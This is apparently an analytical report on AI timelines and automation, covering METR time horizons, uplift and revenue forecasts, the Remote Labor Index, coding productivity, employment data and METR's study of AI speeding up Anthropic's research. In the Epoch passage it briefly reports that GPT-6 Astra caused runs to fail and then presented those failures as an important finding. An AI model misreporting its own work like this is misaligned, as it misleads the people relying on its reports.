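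Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measurements reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people. Very few of the tasks involve working with others or coping with scarce resources, and mistakes have consequences in few of them. The timing objection weakens the horizon estimates more than the trend. If METR overestimated every task's length by the same factor, the doubling time would stay the same. It would change only if the factor were larger for long tasks than for short ones, which is possible, since METR estimated the lengths of most long tasks instead of timing people on them.

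Unrealistic tasks are the bigger problem. Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and that the OpenAI figure is 33 times shorter than one would predict from the Epoch Capabilities Index. If that gap stayed constant, it would delay any given horizon by about five doublings, or 22 months at 131 days each. The horizon is longer at 50% reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, so their 50% horizon was probably around two or three hours. Agents with this record are useful to someone who can check their work, but they are far from replacing that person.

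METR began to address this in November, when it updated its measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful.

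### Uplift

The AI Futures Project now gives most weight to the uplift of a company's software engineers. It assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Subtracting 1 leaves only the part that AI contributes, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The calculation needs three numbers:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (current uplift − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, the doublings take just over 21 months, and Lifland and colleagues give the resulting date as May 2028.

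The doubling time comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's employees, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But the second survey followed the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview, which was well ahead of Anthropic's usual rate of progress. After correcting for this, the group got about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly.

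The surveys are weak evidence of a trend because they covered different groups of employees, and the first included only heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool. Employees also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A constant overestimate would matter less, but if employees became more enthusiastic between the surveys, the estimated doubling time would be too short.

The current level of uplift is also uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because a METR study found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably an underestimate. The table shows how the date changes with each number, starting from mid-August 2026.

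| Current uplift | Required uplift | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 5 months | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.5 months | 4.25 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 months | 4.95 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 months | 2.66 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 5 months | 6.57 | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 20 | 5 months | 8.89 | April 2030 |

Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the figure the full AI Futures Model gives, delays the forecast date by only four months. This low sensitivity is the method's main advantage over using time horizons, where forecasters can't agree whether an Automated Coder needs a horizon of a month, a year or something longer. Its main disadvantage is that uplift is much harder to measure. Changing the estimate of current uplift from 1.04 to 4 moves the date by more than two and a half years.

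More recent reports are even higher. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), employees using Anthropic's strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. With an uplift of 12 in November, the same formula would give an Automated Coder by about March 2027. But Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as before, so either the employees exaggerated or most of the time they saved did not lead to faster progress.

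The full AI Futures Model treats coding as a range of tasks of varying difficulty, which AI takes over gradually. The forecasters enter today's uplift and its doubling time, and the model calculates how hard the remaining tasks are and how capable an AI must be to do them all. Uplift grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as AI takes over the last tasks, because the rest of the work no longer has to wait for people.

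### Revenue

Revenue is the easiest of these quantities to measure. The simplest version of the method extends the growth in AI companies' revenue until that revenue makes up most of the world economy. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* started with about $20 billion a year in late 2025 and, with revenue growing 4.1-fold annually, reached $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But every earlier technology industry stopped growing long before that point. AI could be an exception because it could in principle do any kind of work, but the calculation only assumes this.

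The version in the AI Futures Model uses revenue to estimate how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project found that the leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It extends that relationship to the revenue it would expect a company to have when it first built an Automated Coder, and uses the corresponding score as the requirement.

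Nobody knows what that revenue would be. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026. If its revenue grew sixfold a year, which is within the group's central range of fivefold to sevenfold, it would reach $1 trillion in spring 2028 and $10 trillion in summer 2029. A company might earn either amount with AI that still needed human engineers, or it might build an Automated Coder and keep it for its own research. Revenue also depends on prices and on how much of a company's computing power is used to serve customers. The group allows for this only roughly, by assuming slower growth than Anthropic's recent tenfold a year.

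### Why the methods agree

In August, Kokotajlo's calculations from time horizons, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date for an Automated Coder. He described the three results as independent and said he had guessed the settings separately, without working out what dates they would produce. In a footnote, however, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have chosen settings that confirmed their existing views. They tried to choose settings before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the result of the simple uplift calculation when he chose his.

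The three methods share much more than the person who chose their numbers. Each sets a requirement, and the same projection of effective compute determines when AI will meet it, so all three dates are too early if chips or better AI methods arrive late. The methods also use data from the same few models. A strong release such as Claude Mythos Preview lengthens time horizons, raises employees' estimates of uplift and brings in customers at about the same time. The trends are also connected partly by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the group uses to predict revenue and, in Anthropic's version, used to correct the growth in uplift.

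Forecasters who use all three methods still reach different dates. The group's August medians were more than two years apart, partly because of adjustments made outside the model. This suggests that a forecaster's judgement affects the date more than the choice of trend does.

The agreement is still useful because uplift and revenue give a way to estimate the date even if no time horizon turns out to correspond to an Automated Coder. It does much less to protect the forecast from error if AI progress as a whole slows down.

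Kokotajlo also moved his date one month earlier because progress had closely followed the scenario in AI 2027. This comparison isn't independent either, since it uses some of the same evidence about uplift and revenue, and he helped write the scenario.

### From automated coding to most cognitive work

All three trends give a date only for an Automated Coder. To estimate when AI could do most cognitive work, the AI Futures Model adds a second calculation of how quickly AI can improve itself.

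Once AI does all the coding, researchers can set up experiments much faster, but they still need computing power to run them and judgement to choose them. The next stage therefore depends mostly on that judgement, known as research taste. The model estimates how good AI's taste is when coding becomes fully automated and how quickly it improves after that. Lifland's central assumption is that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times a typical researcher's. The AI Futures Project has seen preliminary results suggesting that Claude Opus 5 already matches human experts' taste on research tasks with checkable results, though less checkable research might be harder.

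After AI replaces the human researchers, the pace of progress depends on whether better taste makes up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If it does, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it doesn't, progress slows until the company gets more computing power. In August the group also began to account for the time needed to train a new model with each set of improvements, which makes very rapid progress less likely in the forecast.

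The final step, from AI research to other kinds of work, is the roughest. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* calls its conversion of research ability into general ability very rough, and Kokotajlo said he trusted the model more on when an Automated Coder would arrive than on what would happen afterward. A forecast for bookkeeping or legal work depends on an estimate for coding, another for AI research, and an assumption that ability in those fields carries over to other work. Someone could accept the date for an Automated Coder and still expect most office work to be automated much later.

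### What if the largest training run stops growing?

Some methods calculate the effect of larger training runs, while others extend a trend from a period when training runs were getting larger.

| Method | Source of the requirement | Growth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Compute needed to train something like a human brain | Part of the calculation |
| Full Takeoff Model, GATE | The same, with a gap between partial and full automation | Part of the calculation |
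| AI Futures Model | Trend in time horizon, uplift or revenue | Part of the calculation |
| Time horizon extended by date | A guess at the necessary horizon | Not included |
| Uplift extended by date | A guess at the necessary uplift | Not included |
| Revenue extended by date | Most of the world economy | Not included |

A forecast that extends the time-horizon trend by date still depends on compute, even if compute isn't in the formula. Time horizons doubled every few months while companies were improving their methods, adding reinforcement learning and buying more chips. Extending the trend assumes that the combined effect of these changes will continue.

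Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year because training compute grows fourfold and methods improve 2.5-fold. A thousandfold increase then takes three years. If the largest run stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, it would take seven and a half years. An Automated Coder due in 2029 would instead arrive around 2034. People using the simple trend would not predict this delay, because their calculation would stay the same.

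Methods might improve faster than that as AI does more of the research. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident the recent acceleration at Anthropic did not come from faster growth in training compute, and that METR attributes most of it to AI. But this assessment covers only the change in pace, so we can't tell from it how fast Anthropic would have progressed with no growth in compute.

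A company could also stop making its largest training run bigger without buying fewer chips. It could use the chips for experiments, for reinforcement learning on smaller models or to run more copies of its agents. Seven and a half years would then be too long an estimate, because more experiments would probably lead to better methods. If the company ran short of chips altogether, its researchers would have less computing power to test new ideas, and the estimate would be too short.

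## How much cognitive work does AI do now?

AI now helps with a large amount of cognitive work but does only a small part of it from start to finish. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of real freelance projects, the strongest model produced acceptable work for 15.8% of projects in July 2026, up from a best result of 2.5% in October 2025. About half of American employees use AI at work at least occasionally. Nobody has yet cleanly separated AI's effect on employment from the effects of other causes.

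### Tests on paid projects

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) to measure how often AI can finish a whole job that someone would pay for. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work. They discarded unsuitable projects and ended up with 240, most of them from these freelancers. The projects include animated advertisements, floor plans, games, data analysis and sound editing. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

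The AI gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished work. Three evaluators then compare it with the professional's version. A project counts as automated if most of them think that the AI's work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but they spent only about 11 minutes on each comparison, so they may have missed faults that a client would find later.

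Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July results alongside earlier ones:

| System | Projects completed to a professional standard |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

Some reports, including The Decoder's, put Fable 5 at 16.1% because evaluators had at first scored only 218 of the projects. All these results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the current rate is probably higher.

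Part of the increase came from giving the AI more resources. In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the original spending limit was $30 per project. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety raised this to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more to run, and gave each model a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs. A second AI agent criticised the first one's work until it found nothing more to fix or the money ran out. Businesses can do all of this too, so the July scores fairly measure what AI could do at the time, but the increase overstates how much the models themselves had improved.

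Fable 5 may not have been cheaper than a freelancer. If it had spent the full $150 allowed for each project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, while the professionals charged $633 on average. The actual cost was lower, because the Center for AI Safety set the limit high enough that few projects would reach it. But a customer would also have to pay someone to find the one result in six that was acceptable.

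In the original tests, the failures were often obvious. Evaluators judged 46% of the AI's work poor in quality and 36% incomplete, including a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. By July, many faults were harder to spot. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety also tried an AI judge, which accepted 18% of GPT-5.5's work when people accepted only 6%. This is a reason to be careful with any test of professional work that is graded by AI.

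The Remote Labor Index's scores don't show the share of all remote work that AI could do, because the index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out projects that involve teamwork or talking to the client. Including those projects would probably lower the scores. The index also leaves out back-end programming, where AI is strong, because evaluators couldn't easily judge it on their web platform. Much of the work it does include is design, video and 3D work, where AI is weaker. On GDPval, an OpenAI test of tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web research, models were already close to human quality in 2025. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the difference between the two tests' results to the content and context of their tasks. GDPval is more relevant to someone who mostly writes reports, and the Remote Labor Index is more relevant to an animator.

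In results from July, AI's success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer, and if anything it rose slightly. This is a problem for forecasts that use time horizons, which assume that longer tasks are harder for AI. Models took minutes to finish some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours, yet they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled musician can do quickly. The Center for AI Safety concluded that it could not calculate a meaningful time horizon from these projects. METR's trend may still be a good guide to software engineering, but forecasters can't use it alone to predict when AI will be able to do a designer's job.

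### Automating a research group's own work

In October, Epoch AI tested whether AI could do its employees' jobs by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to one another's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those standards on average.

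Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against taking this to mean that AI is 65% of the way to automation. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of the models' work or sent it back for revision, and the models may have met mainly the easier standards. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited answers to so short a length that 22% of the runs produced none. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying, which would have left a manager who trusted the report worse off than one who had never asked for it.

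Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. The group now partly automates this task in its daily work. In November it tried again with newer models, and none of the six models tested met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

Eleven tasks at one small organisation are a narrow sample, and research is harder than most office work. But Epoch AI knows the models well and would benefit from automating its work, so inexperience or reluctance probably doesn't explain the result.

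AI's achievements in mathematics are far more impressive. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the next day. A computer can reject wrong attempts at a proof, so one right attempt is enough, whereas an employer needs acceptable work nearly every time and often only an experienced person can judge it. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at work, writes in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest Claude model is "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but that in most actual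 jobs using a computer is only one task among many.

### Programmers write more code than they ship

Software is the field where AI has changed everyday work most, and two studies from 2026 measured how much more programmers produce with it.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who began using an AI tool with similar developers who did not, before and after the change. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The total increase was 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own.

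Much less of this extra output reached users. MIT Sloan, where Demirer teaches, reports increases of about 50% in projects and 30% in releases. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the latest tools, with 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. Demirer and colleagues also found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total app use.

Their explanation is that people still have to do some of the steps between writing code and releasing it, and those steps hold up the rest. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero they are only useful in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers, and the higher it is, the more easily extra AI makes up for a lack of people. If AI and human effort start at 1 and have equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 gives:

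output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling AI effort while human effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an illustration, but any similar weights would also give a ceiling as long as the work needs people at some point.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. AI eventually wrote about 90% of the changes.

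The backlog then moved to code review. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check. Reviewers approved more changes without comment. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company later began to accept some changes with only an AI's approval.

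The two results are consistent because He and colleagues counted code near the start of the process, where AI makes the biggest difference, while Demirer and colleagues followed it to the end. The company got past one bottleneck by giving up some human review, which suggests that part of the gap between writing and shipping code comes from rules that employers can change. The steady rate of reversals is encouraging, though it only reflects mistakes that somebody noticed. Faster review won't help with deciding what to build or finding people who want it, and the flat use of apps suggests that these may be bigger constraints than review.

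### How many people and businesses use AI

A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it every day. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, no more than before.

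The shares of people and firms that use AI don't measure how much work it does. A firm counts as a user whether it has automated a department or occasionally drafts an email with ChatGPT. The share of work tasks done with AI's help is more informative. It was 5.7% at the end of 2025, much lower than any of those shares.

In March 2026 Anthropic compared what AI could do in each group of occupations with what people were using it for. In computing and mathematics, AI could in theory handle 94% of tasks, but actual use covered only 33%. Some of this gap is unused ability, but some exists because the 94% overstates what AI can do in practice. That figure comes from considering tasks one at a time, and in Epoch AI's experience, models that seem able to do a task often fall short of what a colleague would accept.

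### Effects on employment

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring, not layoffs. The two organizations describe AI only as a possible cause.

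Their caution is sensible. In April 2023 the best model had a time horizon of about four minutes, so AI can hardly have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also explain much of it. The figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would otherwise have continued.

Other evidence points to a small effect so far. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) tracks 12 indicators of whether AI is transforming the economy, and seven showed no sign of it as of May. The lab also found that employment trends in an occupation were related to how much people used AI to automate tasks, but not to how much they used it for help with work they still did themselves. In a survey by S&P Global, the share of businesses that said AI had reduced their headcount over the past year was five percentage points larger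 than the share that said AI had increased it. This gap doesn't measure the change in employment, because a firm that cut one job counts as much as one that cut a thousand. Large firms were more likely to expect job losses, while small and medium-sized ones still expected gains.

Freelancers may feel the effect sooner, because a client who no longer needs them can stop posting jobs. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for the whole market. In 2025, new projects had fallen in 11 of 12 main categories, with drops of 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Upwork's managers told investors that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

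Most projects in the Remote Labor Index would count as small contracts of this kind, and AI failed the great majority of them. Clients may be accepting lower quality, though. Someone who would have paid $200 for a poster might accept a worse one that AI makes in five minutes for almost nothing. If so, freelancers can lose more business than the index suggests before AI matches their work.

Some of the demand has moved elsewhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. But Huxiu reports that contracts in generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in number while paying 13% less on average. The two sources cover different projects, and OpenAI has an obvious interest in good news about AI and work. Mazeika and colleagues doubt that moving to new kinds of work will protect people for long. A human calculator who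 lost a job to a machine could learn something the machine couldn't do, but an AI general enough to do all of today's remote work could probably learn the new jobs too.

### Does slow adoption mean that automation is far off?

Sceptics sometimes argue from figures like these that AI able to do most cognitive work must be a long way off. They reason that employers, who want to cut costs, would already be using AI if it could do a job well for less money. The usual reply is that companies would replace workers only some time after AI could do their jobs, because they would first have to change their procedures, settle who is liable for mistakes and learn to trust the results.

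The reply is right in principle, but it explains less about the present than people tend to assume. The Remote Labor Index and Epoch AI's tests give work directly to AI, so employers' hesitation doesn't affect the results, and the AI still falls short on most of the work. Companies that don't yet hand over whole projects are mostly right not to. Slow adoption better explains why many employees still do small, well-defined tasks without AI, even though AI often does them well.

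Today's level of use is a poor guide to how fast AI will improve, though sceptics treat it as one. Between October 2025 and July 2026, AI's odds of completing a project on the Remote Labor Index rose about sevenfold, from 1 to 39 to roughly 1 to 5. (Odds compare successes with failures, so they can keep growing as the success rate approaches 100%.) At that pace, AI would complete half the projects by around February 2027 and 90% by around the end of that year. This projection is crude because it uses only two points, the later one benefited from a better set-up, and the remaining projects may be harder in ways that the first ones weren't. Still, AI's score could be high quite soon even though it is low today.

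Economic effects could also arrive suddenly. Windfall Trust describes a theory in which automation comes later but faster than expected, and the formula for programmers shows how this might happen. Better AI adds little to output while people still have to do even a few of the steps, but that limit disappears once AI can do them all. A long period with little visible effect is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how close that point is, because it would look much the same whether the last steps took two years or twenty to automate.

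Adoption is much better evidence about when AI will replace workers across the economy. A forecaster who expects capable AI in 2027 still has to explain how companies would go from using it for a small share of tasks to using it for most of them. If only 37% of companies can identify any effect on profit, most have little experience to build on.

Companies that develop AI face fewer of these obstacles. Their employees understand the models, get the strongest ones first and spend much of their time on code, which AI handles best. If slow adoption were the main thing holding automation back, these companies should have automated far more of their work than others have.

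## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably already speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic, where METR attributes most of the recent doubling in the pace of progress to AI. Anthropic's researchers have handed over more of their work to AI than most employers have, but they still direct the work and use AI mainly as an assistant. How soon they could hand over the rest depends partly on whether faster research now leads to even faster research later.

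### How the loop works

When AI helps find better ways to train models, the stronger models that result can help with the next round of research. People often call this loop recursive self-improvement, although The Indian Express uses the term only for an AI that designs its own successor without human help.

The loop only keeps accelerating if AI's contribution grows faster than the research gets harder. Suppose AI does all of a company's research. Each time better methods double the company's effective compute, its AI can do twice as much research in a month. But the easiest ideas run out first, so each doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the one before. Then:

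time for next doubling = time for last doubling × (growth in difficulty ÷ growth in research output)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12 × 1.5 ÷ 2 = 9 months, the third takes less than seven, and so on. If each doubling instead took three times as much research as the one before, the second would take 18 months and the third 27. Progress would slow down even though AI was still doing all the research.

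In July 2026 Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discussed a new economic model of this feedback in METR's *Notes*, including whether it could be strong enough to sustain itself. One reason it might not be is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, and so would an AI doing their job. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt that takes this into account:

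speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work by both people and AI, and research compute is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling labour without adding chips makes progress only 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. In the example above, the second doubling would then take 12.3 months instead of nine, and the third would take 12.6. Because of the shortage of chips, each doubling would take slightly longer than the last instead of getting shorter.

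The company could buy more chips if it had the money. Better methods might also let researchers run the same experiments with less computation. The result is also sensitive to the exponents. If the exponent for labour were 0.6 instead of 0.55, the loop in this example would just about keep accelerating.

Steps that still need people would also limit the gain, as they do in programming. If a fifth of the research took people as long as before, research overall could go at most five times as fast. A company could therefore double its pace of research and then stay at that pace.

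### METR's study of Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with more access to internal data on AI research than any outsider had received before. It received benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute figures, and forecasts for a future model. It also saw staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. According to passages quoted by Mowshowitz, METR held about 15 interviews and met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers it considered best informed about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic turned down a few requests for data it thought too sensitive.

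METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

After considering the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and they are less sure about broader ones. METR had reason not to expect a speedup, because research gets harder over time and relies on growing compute, so a company would probably need a lot more of some other input to speed up noticeably.

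Some of the evidence comes from models the public can't use. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic's technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an acceleration of 1.7, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz points out that someone could still argue this from the released models alone.

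METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it calls very uncertain, and none to faster growth in training compute. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure the AI Futures Project used in its November update. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic credited human research for the jump in ability with Mythos Preview, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*.

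Tadepalli argues that METR gives AI too much of the credit. When AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more computing power. Counting this extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50%. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the pace of progress, while doubling labour alone makes it 1.46 times as fast, so labour accounts for slightly less than half of the increase. To double the pace without extra compute, Anthropic would have needed about 3.5 times as much labour.

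METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can spend more on experiments while its training runs grow at their usual rate. But Tadepalli's argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, and direct figures for its research compute would be better evidence. The two sides may also mean different things by AI's share of the increase. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for the whole increase, even though a limit on research chips would have prevented about half of it.

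METR saw no sign that a shortage of new ideas, computing power or data would seriously hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months, and it concluded that there is a significant risk of further acceleration. However, its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident that it found them all. Employees told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. One would expect the pace to double near the start of a self-sustaining loop, but good AI assistants could also double it without such a loop.

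### How reliable is the estimate?

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Even with full access, researchers at both organisations found the evidence hard to interpret and remain unsure how it fits together.

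Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks. His agreement lends METR's conclusions some support, since he has seen the evidence and his company had been more cautious in public. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga (2026).

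METR compared Anthropic's public risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. The numbers are closer than METR's criticism suggests, though. If AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast in October, Anthropic could correctly have said in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace.

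The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it mostly covers tasks that are easy to check, and success on these doesn't always mean useful work. In March, METR found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. A constant gap would not create a false acceleration, but if Anthropic has recently improved its models mainly on checkable tasks, the index will have risen faster than their general usefulness. METR also saw evidence that the index has at times grown more slowly than AI's effect in the real world.

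Another possibility is that Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models. METR's comparison period starts about six months before the first of these models appeared. If Anthropic's scores had risen at the industry's rate, 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 after, they would have averaged about 11.5 points a year over the comparison period. Continuing at 14 would then have looked like a 1.2-fold acceleration. That could explain part of a 1.9-fold increase, but not most of it.

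The evidence was much less clear as recently as spring. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was slightly above the existing trend at 50% reliability and about on it at 80%. He also considered whether a one-off increase in compute could explain the recent gains. METR's data make that explanation less likely, and the unreleased models provide several more months of evidence.

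METR studied only Anthropic, so the same acceleration may not be happening elsewhere. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher, which it hopes to have by March 2028, but no outsider has published a comparable study of OpenAI's research.

### Why estimates of uplift differ so much

Estimates of uplift run from barely above 1 to the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported in October, mostly because they measure different things.

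| What the estimate measures | When | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Time that open-source developers take to finish a task | Tools of late 2025 | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Value of technical workers' output, by their own estimate | Spring 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |
| Speed of technical workers, by their own estimate | Spring 2026 | 3 |
| Code that each Anthropic engineer adds per day | April to June 2026 | 8 |
| Productivity of Anthropic's employees, by their own estimate | October 2026 | About 12 |
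| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve | October 2026 | About 2 |

The lowest figures come from METR, which compared how long developers took on tasks with and without AI. In early 2025, they took 19% longer with AI. In a later round, which METR (2026) reported in February, developers from the first round took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. These reductions correspond to uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04, but neither result rules out zero effect.

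The later round probably underestimates how much AI speeds up developers because of who took part and which tasks they offered. Developers who rely heavily on AI have good reason to avoid a study that may require them to work without it, or to leave out the tasks where AI helps most. METR thinks the speed-up could be much higher for the missing developers and tasks. The tools used in the study are also about a year old now.

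Surveys tend to err in the other direction. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers and asked separately about speed and value. Someone might use AI to make a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour, a sixfold gain in speed. But if they wouldn't have spent an hour on the chart without AI, the gain in value is much smaller. Workers reported a threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value.

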